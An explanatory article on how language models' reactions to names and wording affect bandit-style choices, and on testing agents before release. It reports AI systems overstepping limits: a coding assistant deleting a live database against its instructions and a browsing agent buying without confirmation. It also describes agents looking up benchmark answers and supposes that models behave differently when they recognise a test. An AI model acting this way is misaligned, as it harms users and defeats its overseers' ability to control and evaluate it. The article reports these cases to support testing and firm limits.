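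The model's knowledge was rarely enough by itself. Programs it wrote in one attempt, without corrections, won only 8% of lava games. But the recordings could correct only the assumptions they tested. In the block-moving game, a gripper travels along a row and stops at the end. Some of the model's programs had it reappear at the other end instead. None of the 780 recorded steps pushed the gripper against the end of the row, so both versions fitted the recordings equally well. Whenever Pinductor played with the wrong version, it scored zero. Further play did not reliably fix the error, and three runs that began with a correct program picked up the error during play.

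### When hiding names pays

A developer deciding whether to hide names can compare the regret in three cases. Let $H$ be the regret with helpful names, $M$ with misleading names, and $N$ with the names hidden. If names mislead with probability $q$, showing them gives an average regret of $(1-q)H + qM$. Hiding them is better when this exceeds $N$, which happens when

$$q > \frac{N-H}{M-H}.$$

For Qwen3 with rank labels in Austin and colleagues' clothing task, the threshold is

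$$\frac{0.16-0.01}{0.90-0.01} \approx 17\%.$$

For Gemini with ordinary garment names, the break-even rate is (0.15 − 0.07)/(0.56 − 0.07), or about 16%. In both cases, hiding the names helps if they mislead more than about one time in six.

These thresholds are rough because each regret estimate comes from ten runs of ten turns. If Gemini's true regret with helpful names were 0.10 instead of 0.07, its threshold would fall to 11%. The thresholds also depend on misleading names being completely reversed. If the best-sounding name belonged to the middle option, a model that always chose that option would lose half as much, and the threshold would double.

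OLMo's threshold with rank labels is much higher, at 47%, but only because OLMo does badly even when the names are hidden. A developer could replace OLMo with UCB1, which had a regret of 0.15, and would then benefit from ignoring the labels if they were misleading more than 15% of the time.

The number of turns can matter more than the choice of model. Suppose one policy always picks the best-sounding of three options, while another ignores names, tries each option once and then stays with whichever did best. With only one turn, the second policy has to pick at random.

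| Turns | Loss when ignoring names | Loss when following misleading names | Ignoring names pays above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 on average | 50 | 50% |
| 10 | 75 | 500 | 15% |
| 100 | 75 | 5,000 | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 75 | 50,000 | 0.15% |

For a single choice with no other information, a name is worth following if it is right more often than wrong. A real model might eventually stop following a misleading name, which would raise the thresholds for longer runs, but Austin and colleagues' ten turns can't show how soon this would happen.

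A developer can choose a policy between these two extremes. The system can use names to guide its first few choices and give them less weight as results come in.

### Thompson sampling with a model's forecast

Thompson sampling, a bandit algorithm from 1933, is a simple way to do this. On the news site from earlier, readers click headline A 6% of the time and headline B 4%. Suppose a language model reads both headlines and wrongly forecasts 5% for A and 10% for B.

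The developer first decides how much to trust these forecasts by choosing $\kappa$, the number of past showings each forecast should count as. If $\kappa$ is 40, headline A starts with 2 imaginary clicks from 40 showings and B with 4. The algorithm represents each headline's unknown click rate with a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible rate is. Its parameters are the number of clicks, $\alpha$, and the number of showings without a click, $\beta$, so A starts at Beta(2, 38) and B at Beta(4, 36).

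For each visitor, the algorithm draws a random click rate from each headline's distribution and shows the headline with the higher draw. At the start, A's draw is higher about 18% of the time, so some visitors see A despite its poor forecast. If the visitor clicks, the algorithm adds 1 to the displayed headline's $\alpha$. Otherwise, it adds 1 to that headline's $\beta$. As real results accumulate, the distribution narrows and the draws vary less.

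The table shows how the estimates change if each headline gets exactly the expected number of clicks.

| Real showings of each headline | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/40 = 5.0% | 4/40 = 10.0% |
| 100 | 8/140 = 5.7% | 8/140 = 5.7% |
| 400 | 26/440 = 5.9% | 20/440 = 4.5% |

After 100 showings each, the real clicks have cancelled out the wrong forecast. In general, this takes

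$$n = \kappa \times \frac{\text{forecast gap}}{\text{true gap}} = 40 \times \frac{0.05}{0.02} = 100$$

showings of each headline. If the developer had set $\kappa$ to 400, it would take 1,000. Collecting those results would also be slower, because A would win fewer than 1% of the first draws. A $\kappa$ of 4 would need only ten showings of each, but a correct forecast would then help little.

In practice, the algorithm shows the headline it rates higher more often, so overestimates are easier to correct than underestimates. Disappointing results soon lower the estimate for an overrated headline, but an underrated one gets few showings that could raise its estimate.

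### A live test with readers' comments

Lee and Kang (2026), in *LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation*, tried this method at Naver Webtoon, a South Korean comics platform. The platform shows people other readers' comments to interest them in new comics. GPT-4.1 read each comment and gave it a score meant to resemble a click rate, which the system treated as if it had been observed over 40 past showings.

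One version adjusted the scores for how much a comment might appeal to men or women. Another favoured comments that conveyed what was distinctive about the comic. A control group used Thompson sampling without the model's scores. Each group had about 595,000 users, and the test ran for four weeks in March and April 2026.

The gender-based scores raised the overall click rate by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant, while the content-based scores lowered it by a statistically significant 5.7%. Lee and Kang suggest that the content-based version drew fewer clicks, but from people who were more likely to read the comic. But the share of clickers who went on to read rose by only 1.4%, so reads per comment shown still fell by about 4%.

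The benefits appeared mainly among comments with little data. For comments already shown 10 to 49 times, the gender-based scores raised the click rate by 9.5% and the content-based scores raised it by 7.8%. After 200 showings, the gender-based scores raised it by only 3.1%, and the content-based scores lowered it by 4.2%. Below ten showings, neither version had a clear effect. These comparisons are less reliable than the overall ones, because each version also influenced which comments reached 10 or 200 showings.

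The size of the scores may help explain the weak overall results. GPT-4.1 was prompted to score typical comments between 0.10 and 0.30, but users clicked fewer than 2% of the comments they saw. Suppose the model gives one comment 0.30 and another 0.10, while users actually click the first 1% of the time and the second 3%. By the formula above, correcting the error takes 40 × 0.20/0.02, or 400, showings of each comment, but the median comment was shown 12 times a week.

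The system also used only the last seven days of clicks, while the model's score never expired. For a comment with 12 showings a week, the score kept 40/52, or 77%, of the weight however long the comment had been available. Lee and Kang chose 40 to make the effect of the scores visible and had not found it to be the best value. A company using this method could first rescale the model's scores to match real click rates, then start with a smaller number.

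### Forecasts for the options not shown

In *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits*, Pershin, Golovanov and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to fill in the results that a bandit algorithm doesn't see. The algorithm was LinUCB, a relative of UCB1 that predicts rewards from numerical features. In each round, it picked one of five news articles for a user, and GPT-4o-mini then forecast how the user would have responded to the other four. LinUCB added these forecasts to its records alongside the real results, but gave each forecast less weight.

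They also tested a version that changed this weight according to how accurate the model had been on the articles users did see. The table shows regret after 100 rounds.

| Method | Regret |
|---|---|
| LinUCB alone | 32 |
| Specific prompt, fixed weight of 0.1 | 26 |
| Specific prompt, weight based on past accuracy | 33 |
| Generic prompt, fixed weight of 0.1 | 35 |

The specific prompt included the user's reading history and had the model estimate how likely the user was to click each article. The generic prompt had it estimate the reward each unchosen option would have produced. With the specific prompt and a fixed weight, regret fell by 19%, while the generic prompt raised it. On a second task, deciding which mushrooms to eat from coded descriptions, the generic prompt raised regret from 265 to 295. Pershin and colleagues did not try a specific prompt on that task.

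Each result comes from a single run, and the 19% reduction amounts to six clicks. LinUCB alone was a weak comparison because it had apparently not yet learned anything useful. About 38% of rounds in this dataset include an article the user clicked, so choosing at random among five articles would produce a regret of about 30 over 100 rounds. The forecasts may well help at this stage, but the experiment is too short to show whether they still help once the algorithm has learned more.

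Weighting forecasts by their accuracy sounds safer than using a fixed weight, but here it removed the gain. The weight was

$$w = 0.3\, e^{-10E},$$

where $E$ is a running average of the squared difference between forecast and result. Pershin and colleagues think the formula was too strict and reduced the weight to below 0.02. Yet they also report that $E$ settled between 0.05 and 0.08, which would give a weight of 0.13 to 0.18, more than the 0.1 that worked. Their explanation doesn't fit those numbers, and with one run per method, the difference could be chance.

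Squared error is also a poor test of knowledge when clicks are rare. If users click about 8% of articles, a model that forecasts 8% for every article has an average squared error of about 0.07, within the range that GPT-4o-mini achieved, even though its forecasts don't distinguish between articles. A better test would be whether the model gives higher forecasts to the articles that users click.

### Predicting rewards and proposing candidates

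*Large Language Model-Enhanced Multi-Armed Bandits* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a language model predicts the reward of every option from the results so far, and an algorithm picks the option with the highest prediction. To encourage exploration, the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is, starts high so that different options get the highest prediction, then falls over time. The researchers call this Thompson sampling, although the method doesn't store a forecast with an assumed sample size.

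They compared the new method with asking the model to choose directly. When the task was to match a passage of text to one of ten names, the two approaches did about equally well, probably because the names gave the model enough information. When the options were bare numbers standing for product tags, the new method did much better, and its lead was larger with 30 options. The models were older, mainly GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek-V3. Neither task was designed to have misleading names, and a model with high confidence in a wrong name might rank it first at any temperature.

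A second version guarantees some exploration. If the model predicts that option $i$ will do worse than the best-looking option by $d_i$, the algorithm chooses it with probability

$$p_i = \frac{1}{\mu + \gamma d_i},$$

where $\mu$ and $\gamma$ are constants. With $\mu = 3$ and $\gamma = 5$, an option that looks worse by 0.4 still has a 20% chance. In simulations, this version had more regret than the one based on temperature, but its results varied less between runs.

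A language model can also shorten a long list before the algorithm starts testing. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2026) had models pick ten films from a catalogue of 1,682, then let UCB1 choose among those ten for 1,000 rounds. The rewards came from real users' ratings, with estimates for films they had not rated. Across 943 users, Mistral 7B's lists averaged 735 points and Qwen2.5's averaged 672, compared with 570 for ten random films. With lists of 19, both models averaged between 675 and 678, compared with 617 for one random film from each of 19 genres.

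The models may have just picked films that most people like. When Harris and Slivkins told them to ignore popularity, the rewards barely changed. That is weak evidence against this explanation, because the shopping agents in ACES could not ignore a product's position when told to.

The same study supports leaving the later choices to an algorithm. When Harris and Slivkins gave models a record of past results and asked for the best next action, GPT-5 mini made no mistakes on simple problems with five options. But in a harder task, where the best action depended on a written description of a room, GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o both did worse than linear regression, a basic statistical method that was right only about 70% of the time.

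If the model leaves a good film off the shortlist because its title is dull, UCB1 never tries it, so feedback cannot correct the mistake. Adding a few random films to each shortlist would give such films a chance of being tried, although Harris and Slivkins did not test this.

### Using text without asking a model to choose

Some systems may not need a language model to make or predict decisions. Berdica, Acero and colleagues (2026), in *When Do We Need LLMs?*, converted text into embeddings, lists of numbers that place similar texts close together, and gave these to ordinary bandit algorithms. On tasks that involved sorting questions into categories, including the bank customers' questions that Monea and colleagues used, these algorithms often matched or beat methods built on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, and were far cheaper to run. Both language models are small, so a larger one might have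 done better.

An embedding still contains meaning, but LinUCB starts with no preference for particular words. It has to learn from the rewards whether "fabulous" goes with a good option. The embedding leads it to predict similar rewards for similar texts, which can also be wrong but doesn't favour attractive names from the start.

LinUCB learned quickly with embeddings of 2 to 16 numbers per text, but stopped improving at a low accuracy. With 768 numbers per text, it learned more slowly but became more accurate.

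In a simulated film-recommendation task, language models had an advantage when the reward depended on a judgement about the text. When the reward came from features that software extracted from the text, the best method based on a language model had a regret of 2.6, compared with 8.2 for the best ordinary algorithm. When another language model set the reward, the figures were 35.6 and 43.2. That second gap is about the size of the variation between runs, and a language model may be better at predicting another language model's judgements than a customer's. When the reward followed a simple numerical rule, LinUCB had a regret of 36.6, compared with 190 for a language model choosing directly.

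Berdica and colleagues recommend using a language model if the reward clearly requires judgement. If it's unclear whether it does, they suggest first running LinUCB with embeddings of several lengths. If LinUCB's accuracy levels off close to the language model's, the language model's extra cost isn't justified.

### When feedback can't correct the model

All of these methods need repeated choices and results. A recruiter who rejects an applicant never learns how well they would have done the job, and a shopper who buys one washing machine doesn't find out how long the others would have lasted. In such cases, a wrong expectation has its full effect before any evidence can correct it.

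Companies can sometimes create the missing feedback. For example, an employer could interview a few randomly chosen applicants whom the model ranked low and see how they do. But a hospital can't send patients home at random to test its model. Without feedback, it is safer to hide details that should not count, such as an applicant's name, and keep text that states relevant facts. When names may carry both knowledge and bias, Cuccarese's comparison of blinded and unblinded rankings is an option that also needs no feedback.

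Feedback can also measure the wrong thing. If shoppers click on "Summit Pro Shell" because they like the name, an algorithm that learns from clicks will keep recommending it, and more clicks will strengthen the preference. If the jacket leaks, returns would show it, but only weeks later. The Webtoon test had a similar problem, because people may click a comment out of interest in the comic. The comic alone accounted for 22% to 51% of the variation in comments' click rates, depending on the minimum number of showings required to include a comment.

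A system's own choices affect its data too. Lee and Kang therefore checked the model's scores against clicks in the control group, where the scores had not influenced which comments people saw. Clicks from the other two groups could have made the scores seem better or worse than they were. In the control group, the gender-based scores tended to be higher for comments that got more clicks. A general score for appeal was only weakly related to clicks, and the content-based scores showed no clear relationship.

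Both sets of scores also concentrated attention on fewer comments than in the control group. A stronger starting forecast naturally does this, because its narrower distributions let the same comments win more of the draws. In a shop, sellers whose product names the model scores lower would get fewer chances to prove their products' quality. Lee and Kang suggest rules that require variety or rotate what people see. Such rules would reduce clicks somewhat at first but would produce data about the options the model had underrated.

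## Testing a system before release

The effects of names and wording differed between models, between tasks and even between versions of one model. A shop that wants a language model to recommend jackets therefore can't rely on other people's tests with headphones or résumés. Austin and colleagues advise developers to test in their own environments. Such a test needs enough carefully built cases, but no special access to the model.

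### Deciding what should count

Before running any tests, the evaluator writes down what may legitimately affect the decision. For a choice between rain jackets, the list might include price, water resistance, fit, delivery time, return rate and anything the customer asked for. If two versions of a case match on all of these, the system should make the same choice in both.

Some features are hard to classify as relevant or irrelevant, such as a Singaporean applicant's knowledge of Mandarin when the job advert doesn't ask for it. People who know the job should classify these features before seeing any results, because they may be tempted to call a feature relevant once they learn that the model uses it. If they can't agree, the evaluator can report the feature's effect without calling it an error.

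*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends setting minimum acceptable results before the test runs begin and keeping the measures separate instead of combining them into one score.

### Building paired cases

Each paired case has two versions that differ in one surface feature. The table gives examples for a system that recommends jackets.

| Change | Example | What it tests |
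|---|---|---|
| Rename | Swap the names of two jackets | Whether names affect the choice |
| Blind | Replace both names with codes | How the system chooses without the names |
| Paraphrase | Change "a waterproof jacket under $100" to "need smth for rain, max $100, must be waterproof" | Sensitivity to the customer's phrasing |
| Reorder | List the same jackets in a different order | Position bias |
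| Add background | Include the shop's full instructions and the customer's earlier messages | Effects that a short prompt may hide |

The last change is especially important because large gaps appeared in hiring decisions only after researchers added realistic company text. An evaluator should therefore repeat the other four changes inside the full prompt the system will use.

To blind the model, Cuccarese replaces each name with a code and uses that code in every table, so the model can still connect facts about one company or gene. He also runs the named and coded versions in separate, fresh sessions, because names from the first could otherwise influence the second.

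A person needs to check paraphrased test tasks, because rewording can change the task itself. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to reword tasks, aiming to keep their meaning the same. One task was to find the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located. The reworded version was to find the population of Paris, which removed the step of identifying the city. In another task, a traveller with "3 checked bags" became one with three bags in total, which could include hand luggage. An agent may be right to change its answer after rewordings like these.

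### Cases where names point the wrong way

Suppose that for any two jackets in a shop's catalogue, the one with the better-sounding name is the better buy 90% of the time. One system compares the specifications and chooses correctly in 90% of cases, whatever the names. Another ignores the specifications and always picks the better-sounding name. Both score 90% on ordinary cases from this catalogue.

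To test whether a system chooses by name, an evaluator can give the better-sounding name to the worse jacket in every case. A system that ignores names and picks the better jacket 90% of the time still scores 90%, while one that always picks the better-sounding name scores zero. If codes replaced the names, the second system would have to guess and score about 50%.

Austin and colleagues likewise point out that tests in which all the names fit measure an unknown mixture of learning and guessing from names. A system could score well on such tests and then fail after release in a setting where the names mislead.

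A record of what the system did can reveal that it relies on names, even when the names are right. With helpful rank labels, for example, Qwen3 had almost no regret but rarely tried a second garment. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, recommends basing release decisions on both the outcome and the steps that led to it.

The survey also advises against averaging stress tests with ordinary results. In the jacket example, the second system would average 45% over equal numbers of ordinary and reversed cases. That figure depends on how many reversed cases the evaluator included, so it doesn't describe the system's performance in any real shop. If the shop knows how often its names are misleading, it can weight the two results accordingly.

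Each test of a system that learns from feedback should cover a whole sequence of choices, because an early mistake can persist. An algorithm that ignores names, such as UCB1, is a useful comparison.

### Changes that would happen anyway

The flip rate is the share of cases in which changing only a surface feature changes the decision. Some decisions would have changed anyway through random variation, so the evaluator also has to run the same input more than once.

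Suppose an evaluator tests a shopping agent on 1,000 pairs of products, and one product in each pair is the better buy by a known amount. The agent chooses once with the original names, again with the same prompt, and a third time with the two names swapped. Suppose 40 decisions (4%) change between the identical runs and 110 (11%) change after the swap. The difference of 7 percentage points is the effect of the names.

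This baseline is still needed when the model's temperature is set to zero. Rabanser and colleagues used that setting wherever the model allowed it, and the agents' results still varied between runs. They suggest that tiny rounding differences and changes in server load could be the cause.

The excess has a precise meaning. Let $p_1$ be the probability that the agent chooses a particular product with the original names, and $p_2$ the probability after the swap. Two runs with the original names disagree with probability $2p_1(1-p_1)$, and two runs with the swapped names disagree with probability $2p_2(1-p_2)$. Subtracting the average of these two baselines from the probability that runs with different names disagree gives

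$$p_1(1-p_2)+p_2(1-p_1)-\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]=(p_1-p_2)^2.$$

The excess is therefore the average squared change in probability. If the names completely reverse the decision in 7% of cases and do nothing in the rest, the excess is 7 points. If they move the probability by 50 points in each affected case, a 7-point excess means they affect 28% of cases, since 0.28 × 0.5² = 0.07. So an excess of 7 points means the names affect at least 7% of cases.

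The formula also shows that the evaluator should repeat the renamed version, because its baseline may differ from the original's. This example assumes that both baselines are 4%.

### Direction and cost

Of the 110 decisions that changed, suppose 80 went from the better product to the worse one and 30 went the other way. If the names favoured neither direction, about 55 would have gone each way, with a standard deviation of about 5, so 80 is far more than chance would be likely to produce. Overall, the agent chose the worse product 50 more times in 1,000 decisions. The evaluator doesn't need to subtract a baseline for random changes, because they cancel out on average.

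If the changes had split 55 to 55, the swap would not have changed the overall quality of the agent's choices. A shop might accept that, but in hiring the flip rate would still matter because each changed decision affects a different applicant.

The evaluator then considers what the changes cost. If each of the 80 harmful changes costs the buyer $12 on average and each of the 30 helpful ones saves $5, the total loss is

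$$80 \times 12 - 30 \times 5 = 810$$

dollars per 1,000 decisions, or 81 cents each. If the products differed by only a few cents, the same flip rates would cost almost nothing. For a single sentence or badge, a price-equivalent also measures the effect in money.

Lost interviews and delayed treatment have no obvious monetary value, so it makes more sense to set a separate limit for each kind of mistake. For example, a hospital might accept a system that recommends some unnecessary visits because of a patient's tone, but only if it almost never sends an emergency patient home.

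### How many cases are enough

With 1,000 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the 7-point excess is roughly 5 to 9 points. With 100 pairs and the same rates, it would be about zero to 14 points, so the evaluator couldn't be confident that names had any effect.

For rare and serious errors, such as an agent exceeding its budget, a good system may make none during the test. That doesn't mean it never will. If the true error rate is $f$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent cases is $(1-f)^n$. For 300 cases, this falls to 5% when

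$$f = 1-0.05^{1/300} \approx 1.0\%.$$

If an evaluator tests 300 independent pairs and finds no errors, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. Dividing 3 by the number of pairs closely approximates this upper limit. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, the evaluator would need about 3,000 pairs without an error. Even at 0.1%, a system that makes a million purchases would make about 1,000 errors.

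These figures hold only if the cases are independent. Fifty runs on each of six products also make 300 runs, but they provide much less information about other products. In the worst case, each product either always triggers the error or never does, so the repeated runs add nothing and the test has only six independent cases. If the system passes all six, the error could still affect up to 39% of products, because a system with that error rate has about a 5% chance of passing on six random products.

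A test needs a variety of names as well as résumés. If it uses 1,000 résumés but only two applicant names, a difference in the results could reflect the system's reaction to one unusual name rather than to the group that name is supposed to represent.

### Measuring how reliable an agent is

Flip rates work well for single choices, but an agent that searches several sites, fills a basket and pays can fail in more ways. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University studied how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear reactors and cars, then proposed twelve metrics for agents, divided into four groups. Consistency metrics measure whether an agent behaves the same way when it repeats a task. Robustness metrics measure how well it copes with reworded instructions, changed data formats and faulty tools. Predictability metrics measure whether its stated confidence indicates when it will fail. Safety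 metrics, which they define narrowly, measure how often it breaks rules and how serious the consequences are.

The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, such as finding facts on the web. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from an airline's customers. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the rest. Each agent did every task five times. In further runs, they reworded the instructions, changed the format of the data or made tool calls fail with a probability of 20%.

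Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* publishes the results. The table shows six of the metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

| Metric | What it measures | Range across the 15 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail | 0.55–0.87 |
| Prompt robustness | Accuracy with reworded instructions, relative to normal accuracy | 0.76–0.96 |
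| Environment robustness | Accuracy with changed data formats and tool names, relative to normal accuracy | 0.82–1.00 |
| Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on tasks the agent gets right (0.5 is chance) | 0.54–0.75 |
| Compliance | Share of tasks without a rule violation | 0.67–0.99 |

Most agents coped well with failing tools and changed formats, but rewording the instructions caused much larger differences between them. This fits the evidence from shopping and hiring that wording can affect a model even when the facts stay the same.

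Calibration and discrimination both matter when a system passes difficult cases to a person. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but it has no discrimination, because its confidence doesn't indicate which cases need checking. Newer models were better calibrated, and their discrimination improved on τ-bench but not noticeably on GAIA.

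Prompt robustness is the metric closest to a flip rate, but it compares averages, so it misses changes that cancel out. An evaluator should also count the individual changes.

Outcome consistency can be converted into the baseline from the invented example. If an agent succeeds in a share $\hat p_t$ of its runs on task $t$, its score over $T$ tasks is

$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat p_t-1)^2.$$

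A task scores 1 if all five runs succeed or all five fail, 0.36 if four succeed, and 0.04 if three succeed. For five runs, the share of pairs with different results is $0.625(1-C)$, where $C$ is the score. By this calculation, two runs of the same task had different results about 8% of the time for the most consistent agent and 28% for the least consistent. Both are well above the invented 4%, although these tasks have many more steps than a choice between two products. An evaluator who assumed a baseline without measuring it could easily mistake ordinary variation for an effect of wording.

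### Whether reliability has improved

The study's main finding is that overall reliability improved only slightly over about two years of model releases, while accuracy rose steadily. The reliability score averages consistency, predictability and robustness. It excludes safety because an average could hide rare but serious failures. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. Larger models were generally better calibrated and more robust than smaller ones, but often less consistent.

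The first version of the study, from February 2026, used a formula that mistakenly gave a task zero for consistency unless all its runs had the same result. Four readers pointed out the mistake. The final version corrects the formula and adds newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the researchers report the same general trend.

Part of the slow progress may come from how outcome consistency is measured, because an agent that always fails counts as perfectly consistent. The agent with the lowest accuracy, 16.7%, scored 0.80 for outcome consistency, higher than ten of the other 14. As a weak agent improves, it starts to succeed on some runs of a task but not others, so its consistency can fall before it rises. This happens because the researchers chose to measure reliability separately from accuracy. It doesn't explain the sensitivity to rewording, which has a separate metric.

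In *New Paper*, a post about the first version, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan also acknowledge that reliability could be improving slowly compared with accuracy but still quickly enough to matter. Extending the trend in a straight line would bring agents to 100% reliability in about three years. They don't expect this, because they think each tenfold reduction in unreliability will be about as hard as the last. They also accept that unpredictable failures would stop mattering if an agent were accurate enough, but they put the required accuracy at 99.9% to 99.999% for unsupervised, high-stakes work.

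Later work has mostly adopted or extended the framework. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) calls it a candidate template for testing before deployment. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adds two dimensions, recoverability and governability, for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory. Recoverability is roughly how well a system returns to a safe state after an error, and governability is roughly how well people can control it. This suggests that researchers find the categories useful, but it doesn't independently confirm that reliability has improved little.

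The evidence is also limited to two benchmarks, with one agent design for each, and a language model judged whether the agents had broken any rules. With only 26 customer-service tasks, rare failures are especially easy to miss. An agent that committed no serious violation on any of them could still commit one on up to about 11% of similar tasks, by the same calculation as before.

The tracker's figures show why a developer shouldn't choose an agent by its overall score. The top agent had an overall reliability of 0.87 and an accuracy of 74.6%, but a prompt robustness of only 0.84. The sixth had an accuracy of 71.1% and a prompt robustness of 0.95. Multiplying accuracy by prompt robustness suggests that with reworded instructions, the top agent would get about 63% of tasks right and the sixth about 68%. The sixth agent could be the better choice for a shop whose customers phrase the same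 request in many ways.

### Releasing in stages

Even a thorough test can miss errors, so a developer should limit how much damage the system can do at first. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that companies require minimum levels of consistency and safety before moving an agent from a restricted trial into normal use.

In the first stage, the new system runs alongside the existing one. It receives real requests and the shop records its choices, but the existing system still makes the decisions. This exposes the new system to real customers' wording without affecting those customers. Staff can review the cases in which the two systems' choices differ. The shop can also continue the paired tests by running a sample of requests a second time with the product names swapped or replaced by codes.

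A silent trial can't show whether the new system's choices lead to better results, because customers never see those choices. As with a bandit algorithm, the shop learns only about the jackets it recommends. The next stage is therefore to let the new system serve a small, randomly chosen share of customers.

A small share limits the harm but takes longer to reveal it. Suppose customers return 5% of the jackets that the existing system recommends, and the shop wants to know if the new system raises this to 6%. A standard approximation for the number of orders needed from each system is

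$$\frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2}=\frac{16\times0.055\times0.945}{0.01^2}\approx 8{,}300,$$

where $p$ is the average return rate and $d$ is the difference. That gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise. If the new system handles 1% of 100,000 weekly orders, collecting enough orders takes more than eight weeks, and the returns arrive later still. In that time, the worse recommendations would cause about 80 extra returns. A trial with half of all customers would collect the orders in about a day, but if the fault turned out to be dangerous rather than inconvenient, far more people would be exposed to it before anyone noticed.

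Small trials are also unlikely to reveal rare, expensive mistakes, so a shopping agent needs firm limits on what it can do. Rabanser and colleagues cite two incidents. A coding assistant from Replit deleted a company's live database even though its instructions forbade this, and OpenAI's Operator, an early web-browsing agent, made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Prompt instructions are therefore not a reliable limit, and the payment software itself should refuse any order that exceeds the spending cap or lacks the buyer's approval.

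Walmart's spending caps are one example of such a limit. A cap on each order still allows many small purchases, so a cap on total daily spending is useful too. The shop should also count how often the software blocks the agent, as *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* recommends. An agent that tries to exceed its budget 50 times a day has a problem even if the software blocks every attempt.

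Other irreversible decisions need similar limits. An employer could let a model suggest whom to interview but prevent it from sending rejections. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the more independently a system acts, the more reliable it should have to be. An assistant that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may still be useful if someone checks its work, but the same failure rate could be unacceptable in a system that acts alone.

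The developer should repeat the tests after every model update, since an update can change which products an agent favours. Rabanser and colleagues note that even a small change to a prompt can alter an agent's behaviour, so new prompts and tools need retesting too. If the provider offers fixed model versions, the developer can test a new version before switching to it. Otherwise, the developer needs regular tests to catch unannounced changes.

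Retesting can also produce false alarms. If a developer tracks 20 measures with the usual 5% significance threshold, an average of one will appear to have changed after each update even if none has. The developer can catch these errors by repeating the test on new cases before acting on a surprising result.

### What tests can miss

A paired test can detect only reactions to wording that the evaluator thought to change. An evaluator might check names, badges and product order but never consider how a seller phrases the return rate. Sellers will also keep writing new descriptions after release, some of them meant to influence the model. Adding a sample of recent product pages to the test each month would help, although the test would always lag behind the newest descriptions.

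Artificial tasks can isolate a cause, but they can exaggerate or understate how much it matters in real settings, such as product pages that contain many cues at once. Results from one kind of task also may not apply to another. In Princeton University's tracker, agents' reliability scores varied substantially between the GAIA and τ-bench benchmarks.

Mistakes in the test can also look like mistakes in the system. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the faulty airline tasks, the agents' measured calibration improved. Errors in the answer key had made agents seem overconfident when they were confident and right. If an agent unexpectedly fails to choose the better jacket, the evaluator should check that the jacket really is better before blaming the model.

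A model may behave differently if it can tell that it is being tested. Researchers at Princeton University found that their own setup had made the GAIA benchmark easy to recognize. Some file paths given to the agents contained the benchmark's name, the correct answers were in a folder the agents could read, and in many cases agents looked up answers on websites that host the benchmark. The researchers fixed the files and blocked common sites. These leaks mainly threatened accuracy scores, but a model that recognizes a fairness test could also avoid a bias that it would show in normal use.

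Private test cases and realistic prompts reduce this risk. The evaluator can also use the silent trial as a check, by comparing the flip rate on test cases with the rate on similar real requests. A much higher rate on the real requests would suggest that the test cases were too easy or that the model recognized them. A similar rate is reassuring but doesn't prove that the model behaves the same way in every situation.

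### Legal duties

The European Union's AI Act requires some of this testing for systems it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 9, providers must test these systems before release, using metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. Article 15 requires the systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and perform consistently throughout their life. If a system keeps learning after release, its developer must also reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. A similar problem arises when a recommender learns from clicks on the items it chose to show.

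The EU AI Act's high-risk list includes systems that screen job applicants, prioritize emergency patients, or assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. It doesn't include ordinary product recommendation. The Act does not specify a flip rate or a particular test, so providers have to decide what level of robustness is appropriate and justify that choice.

The EU has postponed these duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

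In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes voluntary guidance on testing AI. In a comment on one of its drafts, researchers at Princeton University argued that current benchmarks measure accuracy almost exclusively, and they offered their reliability metrics to fill the gap.

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless the tool has had an independent bias audit within the past year. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. It can't isolate the effect of a name, because the people compared also have different résumés. To measure that effect, an employer would need paired tests in which only the name on a résumé changes.
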